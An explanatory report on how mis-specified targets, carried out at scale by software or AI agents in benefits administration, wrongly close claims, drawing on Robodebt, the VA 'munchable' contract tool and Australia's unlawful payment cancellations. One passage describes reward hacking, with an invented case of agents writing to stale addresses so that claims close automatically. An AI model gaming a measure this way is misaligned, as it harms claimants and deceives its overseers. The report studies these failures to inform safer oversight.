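# How one mis-specified target causes large-scale harm when many agents carry it out in public administration

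## What a target is, and what changes when many agents carry it out

Public bodies use software to check, and sometimes to decide, who receives a benefit, a pension or a permit. The software follows an instruction that someone in the public body wrote, and that instruction may not match the law. If it doesn't, the software can do exactly as instructed and still, in every case the instruction covers, take money from people entitled to it.

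In an invented case, a benefits office pays an allowance to people who live in the country. Some claimants have emigrated without saying so, and the office wants to stop paying them. It instructs 1,000 software agents to "close claims of people who have moved away", and defines moving away as having left the country in the past year with no recorded return journey. The legal test is instead whether the person's home is still in the country. Border records miss some returns, because a ferry company sends no passenger list or a surname has two spellings.

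Suppose 200,000 claimants travelled abroad last year. Of these, 2,000 emigrated and 198,000 came back, but the records miss 4% of the returns. The agents then close 9,920 claims, 2,000 of them for people who emigrated and 7,920 for people who are at home. About 80% of the closures are wrong, even though the travel records were right for 96% of the people who came back. Every closure has the same log entry: no return journey found, claim closed as instructed.

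The *target* is what the office tells the system to achieve or apply. Here it is a sentence with a definition attached, but it could also be a rule, a score or a prompt. The return record is a *proxy*, something the office can measure and uses in place of what matters under the law. The *mis-specification* is the difference between the target as written and what the law requires. Closing a claim is an *adverse action*, a step that leaves a person worse off, as are suspending a payment and sending a debt notice. The *wrongful action rate*, the share of adverse actions taken against people who should not have faced them, is about 80%. The *exposure*, the number of people the system acts on before anyone stops it, is 9,920.

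An *agent* is software that plans a step, acts through tools such as a database or a mail system, observes the result and repeats, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a language model that answers a single prompt does not count as one, however capable it is.

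Clerks can carry out a bad instruction too, but more slowly. Twenty clerks handling 40 files a day each would need 250 working days to get through 200,000 files. If complaints reached a manager after ten days, the clerks would have processed 8,000 files and closed about 400 claims. A thousand agents handling 200 files a day each would finish all 200,000 by the first evening.

Clerks also differ from one another. One of the twenty might notice last week's school letter in the file and ask whether the family has really gone. Reid and colleagues point out that many running copies of one agent can all reproduce a single flaw in a way that a workforce of independent people would not. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since staff often work through a list without questioning it. An agent built on a language model could also notice the school letter, which a fixed rule could not.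 But all the copies share the model and prompt that determine whether they ask about it, so the office may well get a thousand questions or none.

### Fleets and teams

The 1,000 agents in the invented office are a *fleet*, meaning copies of one system that apply the same target to different cases and never see each other's work. They repeat an error in every case that fits it. The agents in a *team* divide up one task. One might read the travel records, another write to the claimant and another stop the payment, each relying on what it received. An error can then pass from one agent to others that may not see the evidence behind it. An office can have both problems if it runs 1,000 copies of a three-agent team.

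Teams were still uncommon in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. These firms mostly ran assistants for their own staff, or narrow agents that extracted information from submitted documents and answered customers' questions. The exceptions were mainly in programming, where one agent hands sub-tasks to others. None had yet deliberately connected agents across several business functions. The consultation did not cover government, but extracting information from documents is close to the daily work of a benefits office, and for that kind of work a fleet is a more immediate concern than a team.

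### Four failures with the same result

When a claim is wrongly closed, the office usually calls it "a system error". That phrase can refer to quite different faults, which need different repairs.

In the case above, the office chose the wrong target and the agents carried it out correctly. Testing the software against its instructions would not reveal the error, because the software follows them. To find it, somebody would have to compare the instructions with the law, or find out where the claimants live.

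A programming fault occurs when code departs from its instructions. Suppose the office had written a sound definition but the code swapped day and month. Someone who left on 10 April and came back on 3 May (10/04 and 03/05) would appear to have returned in March and left in October, so they would seem to be still away. Engineers can catch this with a few test cases because they know what the output should be.

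A model can also make a factual mistake even when the definition and the code are correct. For example, an agent might read a letter that mentions a claimant's sister moving to Spain and record that the claimant has moved.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by means that nobody wanted. For example, if the office rates its agents by cases resolved, and a claim closes automatically when a letter goes unanswered, the agents might start writing to out-of-date addresses. Developers already see this behaviour in testing, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Reward hacking can be hard to distinguish from a mis-specified target, because both grow out of a gap between a measure and its purpose. But an agent that hacks its reward uses a method the office never wrote down,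 and managers would object if they saw it. When the target is mis-specified, the agents are doing what the managers' own policy tells them to do, so managers could read the whole log without seeing any departure from it.

The main subject here is the failure in which agents correctly carry out the wrong target, and other failures are discussed where they make this one worse. It requires neither ill will nor great capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about far larger catastrophes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They write that a poorly specified objective can make a machine behave dangerously without any malevolence, and that institutions that depend on shared models may fail together.

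### Why public administration is a hard setting

When a welfare department gives software bad instructions, it does so at a different scale from a shop or bank. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers benefits to around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026. A mistake that affected one claimant in a thousand would reach about 23,000 people.

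A public agency's decisions are also binding. A claimant can't go to a competitor as a shop's customer can, and a closed claim stays closed until an official or a tribunal reopens it. Many claimants would struggle to get a claim reopened. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of benefit fraud in Michigan, says in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that people who apply for benefits are already in dire financial straits. Some have no computer or can't meet the short deadlines for a challenge.

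Errors in benefit decisions are also hard to detect. Reid and colleagues attribute the strength of agents in programming partly to the feedback available there, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the result. Benefit decisions are like legal work in this respect, but few of them are ever assessed this way. An emigrant whose claim is closed does not write in, and neither does a mother still living in the country who misunderstood the letter or gave up on the telephone queue, so the office cannot distinguish the two cases.

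### What benefits offices use AI for in late 2026

Benefits offices say they use AI mainly to choose which cases staff look at. Much of the recent activity in the United States concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food-aid scheme that states run with federal money. A 2025 law will make states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost, and states are now spending millions of dollars on AI systems that Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes as untested.

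Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed indicators to look for inconsistencies in cases before staff approve them. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a senate subcommittee in March 2026 that it had read 17,500 cases in three months. Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, links $150,000 of potential payment errors to all 17,500 cases, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes Knezek linking that amount to about 1,500 reads. The errors are only potential in both accounts, and Blake notes that officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked for the department's records on the tool in July.

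Knezek also described the tool's target to the senators in two ways. States Newsroom quotes him saying that it targets the cases with the highest likelihood of a payment error, and then that it targets those "most likely for fraud". These are different targets, because payment errors include underpayments and most payment errors are unintentional. Using the two interchangeably at a hearing does no harm by itself, but doing so in a specification would mis-specify the target in the way this report examines. The department told States Newsroom that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions and that the tools flag discrepancies.

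Nevada has bought a product from the software company SAS that scores cases every month, so that staff can start with those where an error is most likely and the most money is at stake. SAS reports that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results, but its announcement includes no comparable figure for underpayments. According to Blake, the state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects to have it fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to cut the state's error rate.

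Federal rules limit the role such tools can play in decisions. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP, and guidance from USDA (2025) tells states to seek approval before they use AI and to explain how they would audit an individual action if a claimant appeals. According to separate USDA guidance, federal law also requires states to use employees hired under a merit system to interview applicants and determine eligibility. This requirement may change. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) came after the federal personnel office revised its own guidance on merit systems.

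The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model on live claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model helps select claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether the claimant receives the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that some claimants could be disadvantaged.

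A month before that report, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what proportion DWP had upheld. In its reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP gave no referral figures and said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The word "directly" matters because DWP has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag potentially fraudulent claims for Universal Credit advances. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, DWP's own fairness analysis showed that the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review.

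So if the bodies that run these systems describe them correctly, none of the systems decides a claim. By the same descriptions, none is an agent, because each scores or flags a case and then stops.

Advice can still burden people. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that only 20% of the claims DWP checked under Targeted Case Review in 2024-25 were incorrect, so four in five claimants went through a review with nothing wrong. That is a fair argument for choosing cases better, but it also shows how many people a poor choice can burden. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes what repeated reviews did to her. The department knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. The strain of a review is the same whether a model, a rule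 or an official picked the claim.

### Evidence from before agents

The systems that did make decisions are older and simpler. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013, and it treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data, however minor, as fraud. It accused more than 40,000 people in its first two years. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud, according to States Newsroom. In Arkansas, an algorithm set the hours of home care that Medicaid patients received, and thousands lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for over a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*). Australia's Robodebt scheme also used fixed arithmetic, issuing welfare debts based on averaged income.

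Most of the documented harm predates agents built on language models. It came from fixed rules, data matching and staff working through lists. It is still evidence about agents, because much of it arose in steps that stay the same when an agent does the work. Someone still has to turn a statute into an instruction, and the records have the same gaps. The invented office would have closed the same 9,920 claims with a simple matching program.

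The older cases are a poor guide to how often agents will go wrong, because agents can interpret files and letters that MiDAS could not. An agent might correctly see from a file that the family is at home, but it might also misread a letter.

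## When a convenient measure replaces the legal test

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, went wrong in much the same way as the invented office. Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight (two weeks). The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings, but it had no independent record of fortnightly pay. Instead, it used tax records to find the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year, and divided that total by the number of fortnights in the period.

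The department had used tax records more carefully before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reprints the overview of the July 2023 report on the scheme by a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. According to the overview, staff had previously selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, a mismatch between two databases, previously a reason to investigate, could become a debt without any investigation.

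### From a tax record to a debt

Robodebt combined data matching with fixed arithmetic. The royal commission's overview and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people connected with the scheme, describe how it worked:

1. The department took the income that employers had reported to the tax office for each person and compared it with what the person had declared while on benefit.
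2. Where the two differed, it wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, accepted the figure or could not disprove it, the system divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights.
4. For each fortnight on benefit, the system compared this equal share with the income the person had reported, and calculated how much less benefit the share would have allowed.
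5. The department demanded the difference back, and could add a 10% penalty.

(The anti-corruption commission puts the division before the letter and the royal commission puts it after. The debt is the same either way.)

Confirming the figure could be a mistake even when it was correct. Some people logged on, saw the right total for the year and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the department would then spread the money over fortnights in which they had not worked.

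Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose also, for illustration, that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit falls (the "free area") and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The system then calculates that the benefit should have been A$425 lower in each fortnight on benefit, which is half of the A$850 above the free area. Over 13 fortnights that makes a false debt of A$5,525, which the penalty would raise to A$6,077.50.

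For people with steady pay, the same arithmetic gives the right answer. Everyone in this table earned A$26,000 in the year:

| Claimant | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit all year, earns A$1,000 every fortnight and reports it | A$0 | A$0 |
| On benefit all year, earns A$1,000 every fortnight but reports A$500 | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Works for half the year, then claims; employer's figure covers the whole year | A$0 | A$5,525 |
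| Works for half the year, then claims; employer gives the exact dates | A$0 | A$0 |

An engineer who tested the system on the two steady earners would find that it clears the honest one and bills the other correctly to the dollar. Adding a thousand more steady earners would not change the result. The error appears only when the test includes someone with uneven pay, and the tester has to know that the law counts income by the fortnight to think of including such a person.

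The last row shows that the employer's dates could prevent the error. But employers did not have to give the tax office anything more precise than the financial year, and even with exact dates the system would have assumed equal pay in every fortnight between them. Yet The Conversation cites official statistics for 2014 showing that about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, told ANU that the assumption of stable earnings was false and that "we have known this for a long time".

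### What the division cost

The original proposal covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them. In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release covering around 1,000 people to full operation, and began sending about 20,000 notices a week.

The department had reason to expect that most of these notices would lead to averaging. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and the design treated a failure to respond as grounds for a debt. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to the royal commission's overview.

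Officials had also heard about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. It stated that no new legislation was necessary and that the department would not change how it assessed income. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

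In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services who were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal court.

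Robodebt involved deception, which helps explain how the rule got through cabinet and why it survived the first wave of complaints. But the false debts came from dividing annual income evenly across fortnights, and an honest office that had never consulted a lawyer could have issued the same ones.

Two Federal Court challenges to debts eventually ended averaging. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt to zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady over matching periods. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that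 a debt existed. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

The Australian government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which presumably includes people who never paid the debts the government demanded.

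Compensation is separate from the refunds and has taken longer. On 23 June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, which is more than the package was supposed to save. The new payments are due before the end of 2026. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government plans to legislate to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for other benefits.

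The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". One of its 57 recommendations is that agencies make the business rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. That could work well for this kind of error, because a social security lawyer could have found the fault by reading the one rule that divides the total, without running the software.

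### What happens to the things a target leaves out

Robodebt's designers were trying to save money, and their savings target did not include accuracy or the burden on claimants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically, using a person who can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, one for each thing the person cares about. The person's utility, meaning how good the state is for them, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot increase every attribute at once, and each attribute has a minimum value.

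The person cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the robot an objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. This objective is the robot's only connection to what the person wants. The robot changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as the limits allow.

If the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

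This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's welfare falls below any chosen level. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it requires. The second is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The result then holds for any choice of *J* attributes and any method of optimisation.

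The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so an even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in all. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being, it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total of all four rises at first and falls later, so an early trial would have looked like a success.

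Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But somebody then has to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to check the world at regular intervals, and then change the objective or switch the robot off. If the robot may do unlimited damage for a tiny gain, this does not help, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore adds the assumption that the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a mentioned one. The person can then guarantee an improvement at each step by naming the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources needed to raise them, as long as the world does not change too much between checks. A robot that works a hundred times as fast would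 need to be checked a hundred times as often. If the robot also leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, the two remedies together lead to the best possible state.

### How well this describes a benefits office

The model fits the people who designed Robodebt better than it fits the software. The software applied the same division to each case without optimising anything, and the error was there from the first debt. The designers sought to maximise the expected savings, and they did so by sacrificing things the savings figure left out. They deliberately omitted the compliance team's telephone number from the letters so that people would have to respond online. They also left claimants to collect payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Both choices saved staff time and made it harder for people to show that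 a debt was false.

The theorem fits this case poorly in other respects. The system included fortnightly income but had the wrong figure for it, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot correctly measures the attributes in its objective. They also combine everything into a single utility, so a large enough saving can make up for harm to a claimant. Under benefits law, however, a person's entitlement stays the same however much the office saves elsewhere. The theorem also does not predict how many cases it takes before the harm exceeds the benefit, which an office would need to know to set a safe limit.

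Regular correction is the more practical remedy for an office, but in the model the person sees the true state of the world at every check. A manager checking Robodebt's monthly figures would have seen the number of debts and the money recovered, which looked good even when the debts were false. A useful check would have to include actual payslips for a sample of cases. The office would also need to recheck targets that were right when written, because the law can change, as it did before Australia wrongfully cancelled jobseeker payments.

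Even a slightly wrong measure may keep an office from its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that reward a means to an end as if it were an end in itself. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. If the objective also gives even a small reward for staying at the intermediate step, a system that maximises its average reward stays there and never goes on to the goal. In a benefits office, the goal is to pay people the right amount, and debt recovery is an intermediate step of this kind. The result depends on how long the ordinary state lasts, so the example does not show that small errors usually have this effect.

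### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers often discuss such problems as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law is roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once people start using it to guide decisions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four versions, all of which can occur in a benefits office.

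*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. If an office picks the cases with the largest gaps between tax records and declared income, it picks both people who hid a lot of income and people whose records contain large errors. Robodebt's system sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice. An honest claimant whose wages were counted twice would have come near the top of a list ranked by gap.

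*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a relationship that holds in familiar cases breaks down outside them. Each year, staff had reviewed the 20,000 files that looked most suspicious and found real overpayments. The department then assumed that hundreds of thousands of other mismatches also indicated debts. According to the royal commission's overview, the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money for those years.

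*Causal Goodhart* means acting on a measure that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Teams that find many debts may also correct many payments, because both result from careful checking. Ordering the teams to raise more debts does not make their checking more careful.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, people with something to gain learn how the measure works and adapt to it. A claimant who knows that the office relies on tax records might ask to be paid in cash. The office would then miss some deliberate under-reporting while still billing honest people whose pay is uneven.

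An annual total was a poor guide to uneven fortnightly pay even before anyone used it as a target. Goodhart's law is about measures that get worse under pressure, so it isn't really needed to explain the errors from averaging. An office can find this kind of error by comparing the measure with the legal test on old cases, but old cases won't reveal an error that appears only after people respond to the new system.

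### A language model decides what counts as "munchable"

Robodebt's rule was exact, but an instruction to a language model can leave the measure vague, and the model's interpretation then determines the result. This happened in 2025 with a tool that reviewed contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces and pays them benefits.

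In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. By his second day he had a first version of a contract-review tool, partly written with AI. Journalists obtained the code and prompts, and ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* examines them with outside experts.

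The tool ran a language model on each contract twice, first to extract facts such as the supplier's name and the total value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract that VA could cancel. The tool applied a single target to every contract, as a fleet of agents would, although it was not an agent itself because the model only answered prompts.

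VA said its aim was to ensure that each contract benefits veterans and uses public money well. Lavingia's prompt replaced this with closeness to patient care. Under it, bedside nurses (level 0) and "necessary consultants" whose work VA could not do itself (level 1) were to stay. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was classed as "munchable", as was any service that VA's own staff could easily take over. According to the experts, these last two criteria were poorly defined and had the most influence on the results.

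Some of the errors followed directly from these instructions. The model marked contracts for internet service as munchable because a data connection is several layers away from a patient. This was a reasonable reading of the prompt, but no hospital could work without the connection. The prompt did not explain how VA operates or which contracts federal law requires, and the model also marked a core part of VA's purchasing system. More than 500 contracts were listed because the prompt described their type of work as easy to bring in-house. Lavingia later agreed that outside firms might do some of this work better, and noted that VA could not hire replacements during a hiring freeze.

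The prompt also contradicted itself. It protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management", the usual hospital term for looking after medical equipment, as munchable. A careful human reading the same prompt would also have had to guess.

The code around the prompt caused other errors. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and the opening pages of a contract contain little detail about the work. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that VA already had under contract. The experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. The short extract is probably also why the tool found few contracts connected with diversity programmes, although the prompt included instructions to look for them, since such details rarely appear in the first few pages.

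The model's own clearest errors were in contract values. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had picked an irrelevant number from the page. The tool's design also contributed, because it used a model to find values that public databases already listed correctly. Some files were outdated versions of the contract, so the model could misstate the current value even when it read the page correctly. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

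The prompt also listed many kinds of audit and compliance review as exceptions to keep, including audits of medical billing, but the model still marked many such contracts as munchable. In one case, its output described the work as essential for accurate medical records and billing, then classified it as a "soft service" and recommended cancelling it. The prompt had introduced that term for administrative work to cut, so two of its instructions conflicted, and the model followed the wrong one.

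Several of these faults affected the review of a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model wrote "not found" in every field, then concluded that without evidence of direct clinical support the contract met the criteria for cancellation. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices, so the prompt's exception for critical equipment should have applied. With no information, the model should have made no decision, but none of the instructions that ProPublica printed gave it that option.

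Revisions made the target more lopsided. One part of the prompt listed clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and each told the model to mark more contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If people revise a prompt only after finding contracts that were wrongly kept, each new version will tend to cancel more, whether or not it is more accurate.

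A better model could read the whole contract and would probably get more of the values right, but it would still have to decide how many layers lie between an internet connection and a patient. The tool's author had also made its rules public, and contractors soon wrote to ask him how they could keep their contracts. Adversarial Goodhart begins this way, and a better model would not prevent it.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That does not show that the tool caused the cancellations, because VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall and did not explain how it chose them. Unlike a false debt, a cancelled contract harms a supplier first, and harms veterans only if a service they need gets worse.

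VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as "commonsense". He said VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times before VA cancelled or reduced a contract. Lavingia also said that people made the final decisions, and that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. Employees told ProPublica they could not tell who those people were. Earlier in 2025, before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

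## When the law changes or the unit is wrong and the software carries on

Robodebt's averaging rule conflicted with the law from the first debt. Another Australian system cancelled unemployment payments under a rule that matched the law for almost four years, until Parliament changed one word of the law and nobody updated the rule.

The system enforces the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018. Many unemployed people must agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments in return for their payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and contractors known as providers supervise most of the job seekers. Services Australia, a separate agency, pays the benefits and imposes the penalties.

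Someone who misses a requirement without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements, and if so the person enters the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third ends the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

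The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the last step. An officer at Services Australia considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer was not satisfied, they recorded a failure, and the computer applied a fixed rule and immediately cancelled the payment.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, the law required this. Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment if someone persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. The word then changed to "may", so the decision-maker also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

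The software had no step for the second question, and officers did not ask it. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 the system cancelled the payments of 964 people, some more than once, making 985 cancellations in all. (Some press reports give 9,642 people, because in the Ombudsman's report the mark for footnote 2 comes straight after the number 964.)

All 985 cancellations were unlawful, because nobody had exercised the discretion. An officer who had considered the circumstances might still have cancelled payments for some of the 964 people affected. DEWR later reviewed every case, and by 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). This suggests that about two-thirds of these people should have kept their payments.

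Many of the 964 had circumstances that an officer would have had reason to consider. About a quarter had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, but 16% of those using the employment service.

### Why nobody changed the rule

DEWR itself had asked for the amendment. It told the Ombudsman that the aim was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it did not plan to change either.

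In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill and pointed out the change from "must" to "may". Services Australia asked for more detail and said a meeting on the subject was "critically important". After they met, DEWR wrote that it understood there were no impacts on Services Australia, and that the two agencies could reassess if any appeared later. The bill went to Parliament a month later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that there were no impacts.

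Within DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the effect of the new wording. The policy team knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically, and the lawyers knew that the amendment was not designed to support automated decisions, but nobody connected the two facts.

### Why the checks missed it

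Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code and workflows followed its "business rules", the department's own description of what the system should do. Nobody had updated those rules for the amendment, so software that ignored the discretion would pass the tests. The Ombudsman could not confirm that any of these tests compared the system with the law.

Services Australia's quality checks covered whether legislation supported each decision. But the agency believed the law still allowed automatic cancellation, so the Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to have found the error. Another team investigated cases in which a customer had suffered serious harm. It looked for signs such as poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the agency's procedure would not have shown any.

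DEWR's checks were better at finding programming faults. The DEWR *Secretary's opening statement* to a Senate committee in February 2025 lists several that wrongly put people in the Penalty Zone or kept them there, affecting 1,326 people in total. Repairing one fault created another. Engineers could find such faults by comparing the code with the business rules, although the oldest still lasted five years. They could not learn from that comparison that the business rules themselves were out of date.

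### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The *detection delay*, the time from the first wrongful action until someone with authority knows of the problem, was therefore about 17 months. The *stopping delay*, the time from detection until new wrongful actions stop, was almost 10 months for these cancellations. If the system cancelled payments at an even rate, roughly 350 of the 985 cancellations came after the warning.

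DEWR took nearly six weeks to request formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but found that by March it knew enough to pause and had passed the risk to job seekers. DEWR could have paused earlier because an unnecessary pause would have done much less harm than unlawful cancellations. If the cancellations had turned out to be lawful, the government would have paid some people for a few extra weeks, whereas the people whose payments it cancelled unlawfully lost the money they lived on.

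DEWR did not announce the pause in July, and it did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. It first wrote to the people affected in June 2025, eleven months after the pause.

### What the pause left running

The July pause applied only to cancellations for persistent failures. The 2022 amendment had also introduced a discretion in other provisions, including section 42AH, which covers people who leave a job voluntarily or lose it through misconduct. They generally go without payment for four weeks. DEWR paused these decisions on 5 March 2025, eight months after the first pause.

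A further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after 4 July 2024 under section 42AM, which applies when a payment is already on hold and the person does not get back in touch within four weeks. The July pause did not cover these cancellations, and DEWR paused them separately on 24 September.

The Ombudsman does not say when the 45 cancellations took place. The simplest explanation is that the first pause was too narrow, but some or all of them may have come after the September pause, which did cover them. The Ombudsman's second report cites a count by the Guardian of more than 300,000 unlawful cancellations in connection with section 42AM. If that is even roughly right, the system was cancelling thousands of payments a month under this section, and 45 is far too few for the twelve weeks between the pauses. In its October 2025 *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted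 Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, DEWR also promised stronger checks that the pauses "are being upheld".

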